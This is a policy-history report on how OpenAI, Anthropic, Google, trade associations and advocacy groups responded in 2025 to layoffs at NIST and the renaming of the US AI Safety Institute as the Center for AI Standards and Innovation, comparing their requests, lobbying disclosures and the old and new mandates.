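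The Forum asked the US government to coordinate more closely with the British institute, which had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its title a month earlier, and with similar offices abroad. It did not name the American institute, the obvious partner for such work. The Forum probably left it out deliberately, since its members dealt with the institute and the Forum was writing about its British counterpart. Anthropic, one of those members, had asked the White House to preserve the American institute eight days earlier.

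Neither Google nor the Forum explained the omission. The institute's name may have seemed like a liability, because Vance had been dismissive of AI safety in Paris a month earlier, and Google quoted a more cheerful line from the same speech on its first page. But Google did not avoid the word altogether, since it asked for "safety benchmarks". A request to NIST, the institute's parent agency, would also remain relevant even if the Commerce Department closed the institute and gave its work to another team.

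Google's comments are good evidence that it did not want the government to stop evaluating frontier models. But they do not amount to a defense of the institute, because the administration could have granted everything Google asked of NIST and still abolished the institute.

### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI

The government released the comments of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon with the others in April. Press accounts cover only part of what the three companies wrote, so it is unclear whether Microsoft or Amazon mentioned the institute. Axios (2025) had reviewed Microsoft's comments by 13 March and reported that the company wanted investment in AI infrastructure. Meyer (2025) wrote on 17 March, in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, that Microsoft had made its proposals public and Meta had not.

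*What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, an article from the payments news site PYMNTS, summarizes all three. Microsoft asked for a modern electric grid, access to publicly funded data for training AI, and a national effort to teach workers about AI. It also supported the use of AI in defense and cybersecurity, as well as laws against deepfake fraud. Amazon wanted faster approval of nuclear and transmission projects, standards that work across borders, practical training for workers, and more use of AI and cloud computing by federal agencies.

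PYMNTS does not mention the institute in its summaries of Microsoft's and Amazon's comments, but either company could still have asked the government to preserve it. The same article also leaves the institute out of its summary of Anthropic's comments, although Anthropic had made that request.

Meta probably did not name the institute in its comments, but someone would need to check the original to be sure. Meta gave the comments to Platformer, which reported that they do not contain the word "safety". If so, Meta cannot have used the institute's full name. But Platformer's word counts are not wholly reliable. It found "safety" only once in OpenAI's comments, where the word occurs at least three times.

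Meta used most of its submission to argue for open models, which anyone can download and modify. It warned that export controls on these models would leave Chinese companies to set the standard for the rest of the world. It also wanted an executive order declaring that AI companies may train on copyrighted data, and it complained about the cost of complying with different state rules. Eight months earlier, it had joined Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI in urging the Senate to write the institute into law.

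The Forum's comments offer some indirect evidence about these three companies. All three were members, and the Forum publicly supported voluntary government testing, so they are unlikely to have objected strongly to the institute's main activity. This does not show that any of them cared which office did the testing.

No comments from xAI have turned up. The company may have filed some that were missed among the more than 10,000 responses the government received. It may instead have seen no need to file, since Musk was working for the administration at the time and could advise it directly.

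### The requests compared

The table lists the known requests. "Verb" is the word each organization used for what should happen to the institute or, if it did not name the institute, to the government's testing work.

| Organization | Date (2025) | Institute named? | Verb | Function wanted | Condition attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 March | yes | "preserve", "build on" | outside testing for national security risks | none; tests to become compulsory if evidence of critical risk appears |
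| OpenAI | 13 March | yes | "reimagining", preceded by "perhaps" | single contact point, voluntary testing, standards, threat intelligence | relief from state rules on frontier model security for participants |
| Google | 13 March | no | "continue" | voluntary evaluations, guidelines, tests that other countries accept | none; preemption requested separately |
| Frontier Model Forum | 14 March | no | "continue to support" | science of evaluation, voluntary tests before and after release | none |
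| Microsoft | by 13 March | unclear from press accounts | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Meta | by mid-March | probably not, according to Platformer | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Amazon | by 15 March | unclear from press accounts | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| xAI | no filing located | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

No company in the table asked for a specific sum of money for the institute or a law to establish it, although six of them had asked Congress for such a law in October 2024. They might have left it out because the White House cannot pass laws. However, Google asked the administration to support a preemption law, and OpenAI devoted an entire section to preemption, so companies could also have asked for legislation on the institute if it had been a priority.

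### Was OpenAI defending the institute or bargaining for preemption?

OpenAI's proposal can reasonably be read as a defense of the institute. Platformer described the institute at the time as "currently being gutted", and an indifferent company could have left it out, as Google did. Lehane instead suggested a larger role for it, with more agencies to coordinate and classified information to share. He also gave the administration a reason to keep such an office. Trump's officials wanted fewer burdens on AI companies, and a federal office that handled the risks of frontier models would make state rules look less necessary. Asking them to protect a Biden creation because of its work on safety would have been less persuasive. "Reimagining" allowed for a new name and mandate, both of which officials might have demanded before they agreed to let the office survive.

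Lehane's own wording is stronger evidence of a bargain. He placed the institute in a section on preemption and described a framework in which the government receives information and access "in exchange for" relief from state bills. In his interview he called that relief an incentive. He also introduced the institute with "perhaps", which made it optional. The Commerce Department could have closed the institute, opened a new liaison office for AI companies, and still carried out every part of the plan. Without preemption, however, companies would have lost the main benefit of the exchange.

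The inclusion of a federal testing office in OpenAI's proposal does not show that the company valued the office for its own sake, because the office helped the case for preempting state laws. OpenAI could simply have asked for preemption, as Google did, but opponents could then have objected that Congress would be removing protections and putting nothing in their place. By including the office, OpenAI could say that the government would still be watching the most capable models.

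How good the bargain would have been for the public depends on one's view of voluntary testing. A company that joined could have avoided duties that a state might enforce in court, while accepting tests whose results did not bind it. Lehane would reply that federal officials have intelligence and expertise that states lack, so their tests would find dangers that state rules miss. The bill he singled out had never become law, so OpenAI was largely seeking protection from laws that states might pass in the future. In return, it would have offered cooperation that could start immediately.

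OpenAI's record makes pure opportunism unlikely. It had signed all three letters supporting the institute in 2024, and it kept its testing agreement through the layoffs. But in 2024 it had also asked Congress to fund the institute and establish it in law. In March 2025, it requested neither in the section of its comments on the institute, and the only act of Congress that Lehane mentioned was one to override state laws.

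OpenAI's proposal is best understood as a bargain for preemption that would have kept most of the institute's functions, whether or not the institute itself survived. OpenAI had an interest in keeping some federal testing office, because the exchange required one. However, the administration could have abolished the institute and still followed OpenAI's advice, but not Anthropic's, so OpenAI's interest gave the institute less protection than Anthropic's request did.

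## Trade association letters and private lobbying in 2025

While the developers were preparing their comments for the White House, trade associations and advocacy groups wrote to Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, about the cuts at NIST. The associations' main letter on AI defended NIST without mentioning the institute, and no frontier developer signed it. In May, Anthropic joined a request to Congress that named the institute and sought more money for NIST's AI work. Several developers also lobbied Congress and federal agencies directly, but the known disclosures show little about what they wanted for the institute, if they raised it at all.

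### The associations defend NIST

On 10 March, a week after NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, eight organizations wrote to Lutnick about the agency's work on AI. The trade association SIIA wrote the letter and the others signed on, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), a signatory that represents web hosts and data centers. The other industry groups were TechNet, a network of technology executives; the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA); and Engine, which represents start-ups. The remaining signatories were the Center for Data Innovation, which is part of the think tank ITIF, and two advocacy groups, ARI and the Center for AI Policy, that in February had criticized the planned layoffs.

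More cuts were possible when the letter arrived. Federal agencies had until the end of that week to send the White House their layoff plans, Axios reported. Lutnick's department had already dismissed hundreds of people at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and disbanded two expert panels on economic data, according to FedScoop's *NIST cuts would put US behind AI eightball*.

*Advancing American AI Leadership* (i2Coalition, 2025) presented NIST's AI work as something Trump had begun. The signatories recalled that Trump had ordered the agency by executive order in his first term to plan the government's part in setting technical standards, and that NIST had issued the plan in August 2019. They also praised the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems, as part of a "light-touch, non-regulatory approach". They did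 not mention that NIST published the framework in 2023, under Biden.

They argued for keeping NIST's experts mainly on economic grounds. They said foreign competitors were investing more in AI and trying to shape international standards, so the United States needed steady research on standards and measurement to keep its companies in the lead. They warned that "downsizing NIST or eliminating these initiatives" would affect the American industry's ability to lead the world in AI.

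The signatories expected changes to NIST's "personnel and programs", accepted that priorities had to move toward security, and recommended to Lutnick "a reshaped approach" that would apply NIST's expertise to security and economic goals. Lutnick could have closed the institute, kept the work on standards and told the associations that he had followed most of their advice. But testing an AI model depends on the measurement research they wanted to protect, and the institute employed people who did that research. The letter therefore gave some protection to the institute's staff, but not to its name or original mandate.

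SIIA may have written so mildly because it was on good terms with Lutnick. A few weeks before, SIIA (2025) had endorsed his nomination in a letter to the Senate that included NIST among the department's key agencies. The coalition also needed wording that all eight members could accept. ARI and the Center for AI Policy cared about the institute itself but still signed, presumably because they thought a defense of NIST backed by the largest associations would be more useful than a stronger letter without their support.

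BSA, another software trade association, made a similar request that month. Its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, gave Lutnick five recommendations, mostly on subjects such as digital exports, patents and export controls. Nextgov/FCW's *Trade group urges Commerce secretary to support the work of subagencies* (2025) quotes her urging that NIST focus on "the science and security of AI" but does not mention the institute. In 2024, BSA had signed letters asking Congress to fund NIST's AI work and make the institute permanent.

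A third group of industry bodies wrote to Lutnick, asking the government to keep funding NIST at the level its cybersecurity mission required. Friedman (2025), in *Industry coalition urges Commerce Secretary Lutnick to prioritize funding NIST cyber efforts*, reported the letter on 7 March. The signatories included ITI, the Telecommunications Industry Association, the Cyber Threat Alliance and the Better Identity Coalition. A summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists eight signatories, none of them a frontier developer, and gives no dollar figure for the request.

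AI was only a small part of their request. They praised NIST's AI research alongside its work on secure communications and quantum-resistant encryption. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy itself connected the request to the institute, noting that the cuts under consideration could affect AI safety staff.

In October 2024, ITI helped organize the appeal for a law establishing the institute. In March 2025, it signed the letter on cybersecurity but not the one on AI. It may have supported the institute in some other way, but it did not repeat its October request in either letter.

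### Start-up founders name the institute

ARI had already sent Lutnick and David Sacks a letter on 6 March. ARI's executive director, Eric Gastfriend, and 20 entrepreneurs, investors and researchers signed it as the AI Innovators Alliance. Most of them ran small companies, several in health care, and none worked for a frontier developer.

In the AI Innovators Alliance's *AI Innovators Letter to the Sacks and Lutnick* (2025), the founders argued that the government had to improve the science of measuring AI before anyone could tell what frontier models can do and where they are safe to use, and they described this as the institute's job. They noted that Britain, Canada and members of the European Union were setting up their own institutes, and feared that China or the EU would set global rules if the United States did not. They also thought unclear standards would discourage investors and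 make it harder for small companies to build AI into their products.

The founders also asked the government to continue supporting the National AI Research Resource, a program that gives researchers and entrepreneurs computing power and data they could not otherwise afford, and to attract and keep technical staff. They did not mention the dismissals at NIST three days earlier, ask for a budget for the institute or propose a law to establish it. ARI was blunter in its own announcement. MacKenzie's *AI Innovators Alliance Calls on Trump to Support AISI, NIST* quotes Gastfriend, who placed the institute and the research resource "squarely on the pro-innovation side".

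In this letter, the heads of smaller companies said that they needed the institute too, which countered Ted Cruz's claim that large AI companies wanted it to shut out smaller competitors. However, ARI, which had supported the institute since 2024, had brought them together, so the letter does not show how common this view was among start-ups. The founders also had less to bargain with than OpenAI or Anthropic, which could give the institute unreleased frontier models to test.

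### Which developers belonged to the associations

Google and Amazon had the most extensive ties to the organizations behind the 10 March letter. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations*, which lists the politically active groups that receive its largest policy contributions, includes TechNet, CCIA, SIIA, i2Coalition, Engine and ITIF. Amazon paid at least $10,000 to each of the same six groups in 2025, according to its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement*. Both companies also supported ITI, which signed the cybersecurity letter.

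The other developers' TechNet memberships are harder to date. TechNet's announcements that OpenAI and Anthropic had joined are undated. Meta was a member in January 2022, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech opposition to KOSA* (2024), a background document on technology companies' lobbying against a child safety bill.

| Developer | Known ties to signatories of the 10 March letter | Period |
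|---|---|---|
| Google | TechNet, CCIA, SIIA, i2Coalition, Engine, ITIF | 2025 |
| Amazon | TechNet, CCIA, SIIA, i2Coalition, Engine, ITIF | 2025 |
| OpenAI | TechNet | joined on an unknown date |
| Anthropic | TechNet | joined on an unknown date |
| Meta | TechNet | January 2022; unclear for 2025 |
| Microsoft | unclear | unclear |
| xAI | unclear | unclear |

Google's and Amazon's lists cover a whole year, so they do not prove that either company was a paying member on 10 March. Besides trade associations, the lists include think tanks, universities and charities, whose donors are not necessarily members.

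Members arguably deserve some credit for the letter. TechNet promises in its *Benefits of Membership* to lobby policymakers on behalf of its member companies, and Amazon describes the work of many groups it pays as "indirect lobbying on behalf of the Company". An association that regularly took positions its largest members disliked would risk losing their dues, so Google and Amazon probably did not object strongly when six of their grantees or associations asked Lutnick to spare NIST.

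That is far from proof that either company requested the letter. SIIA has more than 350 corporate members, most of which had no model for the institute to test. Amazon says it "may not agree with all the positions" of the groups it supports. Amazon and Google also gave money to Public Knowledge, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Foundation for American Innovation, which all signed the May letter asking Congress to fund NIST's AI work. Neither company signed that letter. If giving money to a group made a company responsible for the group's letters, Amazon and Google would also count as supporters of that request.

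A company's own statements are a better guide to whether it agreed. Google's comments to the White House are dated three days after the associations' letter. Like the associations, Google asked for NIST's technical work to continue and did not mention the institute, so the letter is a fair approximation of Google's public position. Amazon's known comments don't mention the institute, so the letter suggests only that Amazon could accept the request.

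OpenAI and Anthropic had each named the institute in their own comments. If they belonged to TechNet at the time, their association asked for less than they did, and the institute's absence from the letter is not evidence that they had lost interest. TechNet may have left the name out to satisfy other members or the letter's other signatories. Drafts of the letter, or messages between SIIA and its members, could show who proposed the wording and whether any developer asked to add the institute's name.

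### Anthropic signs the May budget letter

On 15 May, 24 organizations wrote to Tom Cole, the Republican chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, and three colleagues responsible for NIST's budget. They asked for $47.7 million in additional funding for AI research, standards and testing in the fiscal year beginning that October. In the letter, published by the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge (2025), they described this money as critical to NIST's administration of the institute. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to sign.

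The signatories took the $47.7 million from a budget request that NIST made under Biden in March 2024, because the agency had given no figure since. NIST had not yet submitted a request for fiscal 2026, and the White House's 2 May budget outline had a single line for the agency and did not mention its AI work. A spending act in March 2025 had extended the institute's existing funding, up to $10 million a year, until 30 September. The signatories did not say how much of the $47.7 million the institute should get.

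They also pointed to the cut in NIST's overall budget, which the April 2024 signatories had complained about and the March act had carried over into 2025. They cited buildings in such poor repair that researchers had to improvise. The institute could lose capacity this way even if nobody decided to close it.

Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI asked for the same sum in an April 2024 letter that the Federation of American Scientists helped to organize, but none of the three signed the 2025 letter. Its closing paragraphs, in which the signatories call full funding "an urgent priority", match those of the 2024 letter, so the three companies had already endorsed much of its argument.

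The whole coalition had also shrunk, from more than 80 signatories to 24, and none of the trade associations from the March letters signed. Most of the remaining signatories were research and advocacy groups. The companies may have decided that asking a Republican Congress to fund the institute was now unwise, or that a request based on a Biden-era budget had no chance. The organizers may also not have asked them, because they had less time or fewer contacts. A list of the companies the organizers approached would show whether the companies refused or were never asked.

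Anthropic's March comments had not requested funding, but by signing the letter it asked Congress for a specific sum less than three weeks before the administration renamed the office. Signing took less effort than writing a submission, but Anthropic stood out more on this list of 24 than it had among the dozens of companies and groups that signed in October 2024.

### What the lobbying disclosures contain

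The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organizations that lobby the federal government to file quarterly reports. They give their spending, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and divide their lobbying into broad issue areas such as taxes or the computer industry. For each area, they list the subjects and bills they raised, the agencies they contacted and the names of their lobbyists. The reports leave out the position taken, so they don't show whether a company wanted Lutnick to save the institute or close it.

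Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2025) covers April to June, the quarter in which the Commerce Department renamed the institute. It lists NIST as an agency Amazon contacted in at least three issue areas. The first included "artificial intelligence safety and research and development" as a subject. The second concerned cybersecurity and AI, including the annual defense bill, and the third concerned cloud security and government purchasing.

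In the first entry, Amazon listed both AI safety and NIST, but the form connects agencies to an issue area and not to individual subjects, so it doesn't show whether Amazon discussed AI safety with NIST. Amazon also listed data breaches, counterfeit goods, privacy and cloud computing there, along with ten other executive agencies and both houses of Congress. Its lobbyists may, for example, have discussed data security with NIST and AI safety with senators. The only AI bill in the entry is the CREATE AI Act, which would put the National AI Research Resource into law. Amazon did not name the institute, the center or a codification bill in any of these three entries.

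The most relevant evidence for Anthropic is from the third quarter, after the renaming. Legis1, a website that summarizes lobbying records, reports that the company spent $1.01 million on its own lobbying between July and September, with an "emphasis on NIST funding". This is consistent with the budget letter Anthropic signed in May, so the company probably continued to raise the subject with Congress. It may not have asked for money for the center in particular, because NIST's budget also pays for a lot of other research. "Emphasis" is also Legis1's word, and companies can't rank their priorities on a disclosure form.

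Anthropic also hired outside lobbyists. The congress.wiki page *Anthropic, PBC* attributes $240,000 over four filings, the latest in January 2026, to the firm Aquia Group. It lists the firm's main subjects as AI infrastructure, export controls, government purchasing standards and the GAIN AI Act, a bill about sales of advanced chips. NIST is not among them, so if Anthropic lobbied for the center's budget, its own staff probably did most of that work.

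OpenAI's known entries are even less specific. According to Legis1, the company paid two law firms about $600,000 each, DLA Piper for work on AI safety and Akin Gump for work on AI regulation. Either description could cover the institute, state laws or several other subjects. Legis1 also names four bills on which OpenAI lobbied, and neither of the 2024 bills to codify the institute is among them. One of the four, the NO FAKES Act of 2024, dates from the previous Congress, so some entries may describe old work carried over from earlier reports.

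Total lobbying spending reflects a company's size and range of interests more than its commitment to the institute. Issue One, a campaign group, counted $26.29 million in 2025 spending by Meta and just under $3 million by OpenAI, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Amazon reported spending $17.73 million, but its lobbyists also worked on postal rates, drones, immigration and taxes. The evidence of lobbying on NIST's budget is strongest for Anthropic, which spent $3.1 million according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), less than an eighth of Meta's total.

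The lobbying reports for January to March matter most for the layoffs, since the threat to the institute's staff arose and receded in that quarter. Legis1's *Amazon Corporate LLC Shells Out $4.33 Million for Sweeping Q1 2025 Lobbying* gives Amazon's spending for those months, but the total does not show whether the company lobbied on the institute. It is also unclear whether Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI named NIST or its testing office in their reports for any quarter of 2025. Anyone can check those reports, which are public, but a report that named the institute would still not show the company's position.

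### Private contacts

The most direct claim of informal help is still Axios' March reference to the tech industry's "general support", which named no company. The reports on the association letters in Axios, FedScoop and Nextgov/FCW mention no call or meeting in which a developer asked officials to protect the institute. This is weak evidence that no developer defended the institute privately, because the reporters were writing about open letters and were not investigating private lobbying.

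Amazon's report is the closest thing to documentary evidence of private contact. It shows that the company's lobbyists approached both NIST and the Commerce Department that spring, though they had many reasons to contact them. Developers with testing agreements also dealt routinely with the institute's staff, and a conversation between engineers about a test would not normally count as lobbying.

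Some influence may never appear on the disclosure forms. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that is often critical of large technology companies, argues in *Google ‘Shell Game’ Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View* that a little-known legal strategy helped Google keep lobbying by its executives out of its reports. Google's declared spending exceeded $21 million in 2018 and fell by two-thirds over the next two years, partly because it dismissed outside lobbying firms. The dispute predates the institute and proves nothing about 2025, but it shows why an executive's call to Lutnick might not appear in a company's quarterly report. Lutnick's calendar and the Commerce Department's correspondence from February to May 2025 would be better places to look for such contact.

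## June 2025: the new name, the narrower mandate and the firms' reactions

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office stayed inside NIST and kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new list of tasks left out bias and civil rights, and added studying foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation. Three trade associations welcomed the change, while early news reports quoted none of the seven developers. Several of the center's tasks resemble the companies' March requests, but Biden had already given the institute most of those tasks.

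### The revised consortium agreement

The first sign of a changed mandate came in early March, when NIST sent a revised research agreement to the members of the institute's consortium. The developers were still preparing their comments for the White House. Wired reported the revision that month. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST told scientists working with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. In the previous version, NIST had strongly encouraged them to find and correct discrimination by AI models based on, for example, race, gender, age or economic status.

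Biometric Update traced the revision to Trump's January order on AI, which targeted "ideological bias". In April, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

Six of the seven developers, all except xAI, had joined the consortium in 2024, so they had a direct reason to comment. Biometric Update names no member company that objected, despite its headline about a "spooked" industry. It quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called the administration's policy a "witch hunt in academia" and warned that it could drive scientists abroad. LeCun was criticizing the wider policy, not the consortium agreement, and the article does not present his view as Meta's.

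When NIST changed the consortium again in 2026, it required existing members to sign an amendment. It may have done the same in March 2025, in which case a company that disliked the new wording could have refused to sign. MeriTalk named Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members in 2026, so they apparently did not leave over the revision. They gave up little by staying, because they could still study safety and fairness in their own laboratories. Their continued membership therefore shows only that they tolerated the change.

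### From "Safety and Leadership" to "Standards and Innovation"

On 29 May two sources told Axios that the administration planned to call the office the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, in which the office kept largely the same responsibilities, including work with other countries. The name Lutnick announced five days later did not include "Safety". Officials may have removed the word at the last moment, or they may already have abandoned the name the sources described.

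The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) presents the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This described the institute poorly, since it published voluntary guidance and had no power to regulate. He may have meant Biden's AI policy as a whole. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) notes that Biden's executive order had required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the government, but Trump had already revoked that order in January.

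In the same statement, Lutnick said the center would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards". Carvão (2025), a former IBM executive and senior fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, found this somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick had just promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The department's press office did not immediately respond to questions about how the new office differed from the old one, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers.

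### The two mandates compared

The department listed six tasks for the center. The best comparison is with the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (October 2024), in which Biden set out the institute's testing role. In the table below, "dropped" means the department left a subject out of its list, though the staff may have continued to work on it.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | Center, June 2025 | Change |
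|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with industry | primary contact for developers on voluntary testing | primary contact for industry on testing and joint research | kept |
| Agreements | voluntary, with developers | voluntary, with developers and evaluators | kept and extended |
| Timing of tests | before and after public release | not specified | dropped |
| Security risks | cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy and others | "demonstrable risks, such as" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | autonomy dropped |
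| Rights | privacy, discrimination and bias, freedom of expression and others | not listed | dropped |
| Guidance | safety, security and trustworthiness | security; help for industry with voluntary standards | narrowed |
| AI-generated content | watermarking and authentication | not listed | dropped |
| Foreign AI systems | not part of the testing role in the memorandum | capabilities, adoption, back doors and covert influence | added |
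| Other agencies | work with defense, energy and intelligence agencies | the same, plus Homeland Security and the White House science office | kept |
| Work abroad | cooperation with allies | opposition to "burdensome" foreign rules; American dominance of standards | redirected |

The center's role as industry's main contact dated from Biden's memorandum, which had given it to the institute. The White House fact sheet from October 2024, which the American Presidency Project has archived, describes the institute as industry's "primary port of contact" in the government. Lutnick mentioned joint research as well as testing, but the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic had already covered both.

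The clearest loss was the work on rights. Biden had told the institute to consider, where appropriate, whether models threatened privacy, discriminated against people or endangered freedom of expression. The department included none of this in the center's six tasks, which also never mention the word "safety". It also left out watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that people can recognize it. In March 2024, Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, had called watermarking a focus of the office, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025).

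The department narrowed the institute's advisory work too. Under Biden's memorandum, the institute was to be the main channel for recommendations on reducing risk, according to an analysis by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Lutnick's list includes evaluating models and writing guidelines, but not recommending changes to a developer after a test. The center could still make such recommendations under its voluntary agreements.

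The center's freedom to investigate future dangers depended on the meaning of "demonstrable risks". The phrase could mean only harms that someone can already show, which would leave little room for research on what more capable models might do, or it could mean any danger that a test can reveal. The words "such as" also allowed officials to study risks beyond the three examples. But system autonomy, roughly a model's ability to act without human direction, had been on Biden's list and was missing from Lutnick's. Anthropic had reason to care about this omission, since in March it had told the White House to expect systems that could work alone for days or weeks.

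The center would assess what adversaries' AI systems could do, how widely people were adopting them, and who was ahead in the international competition. It would also check those systems for security flaws, including back doors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to access or control a system. These tasks gave the administration a reason to keep expert testers even if it cared little about the risks of American models.

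The institute's work abroad had already served some commercial purposes. Nextgov reports that it had talked with allied governments about giving companies a level playing field. But Lutnick asked the center to guard against foreign regulation of American technology, which could put the center in conflict with some of the governments whose testers had partnered with the institute.

The department gave the center no budget, staffing level or legal basis of its own, so its position was as insecure as the institute's had been.

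### The associations welcome the center

Nextgov, CIO Dive and Broadband Breakfast quoted no frontier developers or executives in their reports on the announcement. Companies may have commented on social media or to other outlets, so these reports do not establish that all seven were silent. They also do not show whether any developer was welcoming, neutral or critical in June.

The companies may have been paying more attention to Congress. CIO Dive observed that the renaming caused much less of a stir than a proposal in Trump's tax and spending bill for a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws. The moratorium would have affected the companies' legal duties, whereas the renaming changed the tasks of an office they dealt with voluntarily.

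The software association BSA gave the warmest response. BSA (2025) said on 4 June that it "welcomes the transformation" of the institute and expected the center to bring clarity and consistency to the government's approach to AI testing. Aaron Cooper, its senior vice president for global policy, praised the decision to make the center industry's main contact for testing and research. The institute had held that role since October, which suggests that BSA was at least as pleased that the office survived as it was with the changes. BSA did not comment on the lost work on bias.

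ITI, the association that had helped organize the October 2024 letter, also welcomed the announcement. Courtney Lang, its vice president of policy, told CIO Dive that the "continued emphasis" on voluntary testing would promote innovation and protect national security. She urged the administration to work with Congress to give the center and NIST enough resources. CIO Dive noted that proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff had raised doubts about NIST's capacity.

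SIIA, which wrote the 10 March letter defending NIST, accepted the new mandate and then asked for money to carry it out, as ITI did. According to its June newsletter (SIIA, 2025), it issued a statement supporting Lutnick's plans and sent congressional leaders a coalition letter that month asking for robust funding for federal research agencies, including NIST.

All three associations had signed the October 2024 letter asking for a permanent institute, and none publicly regretted the loss of the old name. They may not have changed their minds, since the center kept the voluntary testing they had supported in the letter. As in March, the developers that funded the associations may not have shared their view.

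### Advocates and academics disagree about continuity

ARI, which had defended the institute by name in March, welcomed the announcement. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, who saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson credited support from both parties, industry groups and the public, and said lawmakers now had to give the center enough resources and authority.

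ARI also took comfort from the president's budget outline, which proposed maintaining funding for AI research. That was weak reassurance, because the outline did not mention NIST's AI work and the money could have gone to other agencies. ARI had a practical reason to sound positive, since it would need to work with the administration to get the resources it wanted.

Carvão at first responded neutrally, seeing the announcement as confirmation that the administration was committed to AI standards but had shifted its emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A month later he was much more critical. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued that the administration had replaced a commitment to long-term safety and public accountability with a preference for speed and competitiveness. They feared that an office focused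 on security would study what it could easily measure and neglect wider harms.

Carvão and his co-authors, two Harvard undergraduates, disagree with Carson because they define the institute's core mission differently. Carson meant testing models for dangerous capabilities, and Lutnick kept most of that work. Carvão and his co-authors started from the institute's founding premises that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that safety depends on science. They wanted the office to reduce harm of every kind and to give academics and the public a say in its standards. The new mandate was a real retreat from those aims, but a company that mainly wanted federal help with cyber and biological tests would have noticed little difference.

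Carvão and colleagues also analyzed the public comments on the AI Action Plan. They classified a minority of submissions from large technology companies (41 percent) as supporting "accelerationism", by which they meant putting innovation and speed first, while close to 94 percent of civil society respondents focused on the public interest and responsible AI. These figures cover attitudes to AI policy in general, so they don't show how many respondents wanted the institute renamed.

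A June commentary in Tech Policy Press, an online publication, was also critical. It called the renaming "unsurprising" at a time when the technology industry was comfortable with the government and "taking advantage of the moment". But the industry's comfort with the government is not evidence that any company asked for the new mandate.

### Did the developers get what they had asked for?

Carvão and colleagues connected the center to OpenAI's March proposal for a "front door" to the federal government. The two are similar, and some of the center's other tasks resemble requests from Anthropic and Google. But a match is weak evidence of influence if the administration could have taken the same idea from elsewhere. The table compares the center's main features with the March requests and other possible sources.

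| Feature of the center | Similar request in March | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the Commerce Department | Anthropic | the existing arrangement |
| Main contact for industry | OpenAI | Biden's memorandum |
| Voluntary tests for security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Frontier Model Forum | Biden's memorandum |
| Work with defense and intelligence agencies | Anthropic, OpenAI | Biden's memorandum |
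| Tests of foreign systems | Anthropic, OpenAI | wider concern about Chinese technology |
| Agreements with evaluators | Google, loosely | unclear |
| Opposition to foreign regulation | Google, loosely | Vance's speech in Paris |
| Focus on "demonstrable" risks | none known | Representative Obernolte's 2024 bill |
| Name without "Safety" | none known, though OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the institute | Obernolte's bill; the British renaming |
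| No work on bias | none known | Trump's January order; the British example |

The most obvious resemblances are the weakest evidence that the companies influenced Lutnick. He could have copied the contact role, the voluntary security tests and the cooperation between agencies from the memorandum without reading any of their comments.

The Republican Jay Obernolte had already proposed writing into law a version of the office that suited his party better. His bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), would have set up a center to ensure "continued United States leadership" in evaluating AI systems, support voluntary standards and measure models' capabilities over time. *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* (Baksh, 2025) reports that he said at a February 2025 hearing that he would try again that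 year. His design was therefore familiar in Washington when Lutnick's department was choosing a new one.

Obernolte's bill also contains the phrase "demonstrable safety risks", but these were only one part of the research it would have required on risks "across several timescales". Lutnick made demonstrable risks the focus of the center's evaluations. He also went further than Obernolte in dropping the word "safety", which Obernolte had removed from the center's name but kept throughout its purposes.

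The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its endorsers, along with ITI and ARI. By September 2024, three of the seven developers had thus publicly accepted a federal testing center without "safety" in its name, and they may have had little objection to a similar name in June 2025. If Lutnick did borrow from Obernolte, the proposal he drew on had industry support, though an endorsement does not show that the companies helped to write it.

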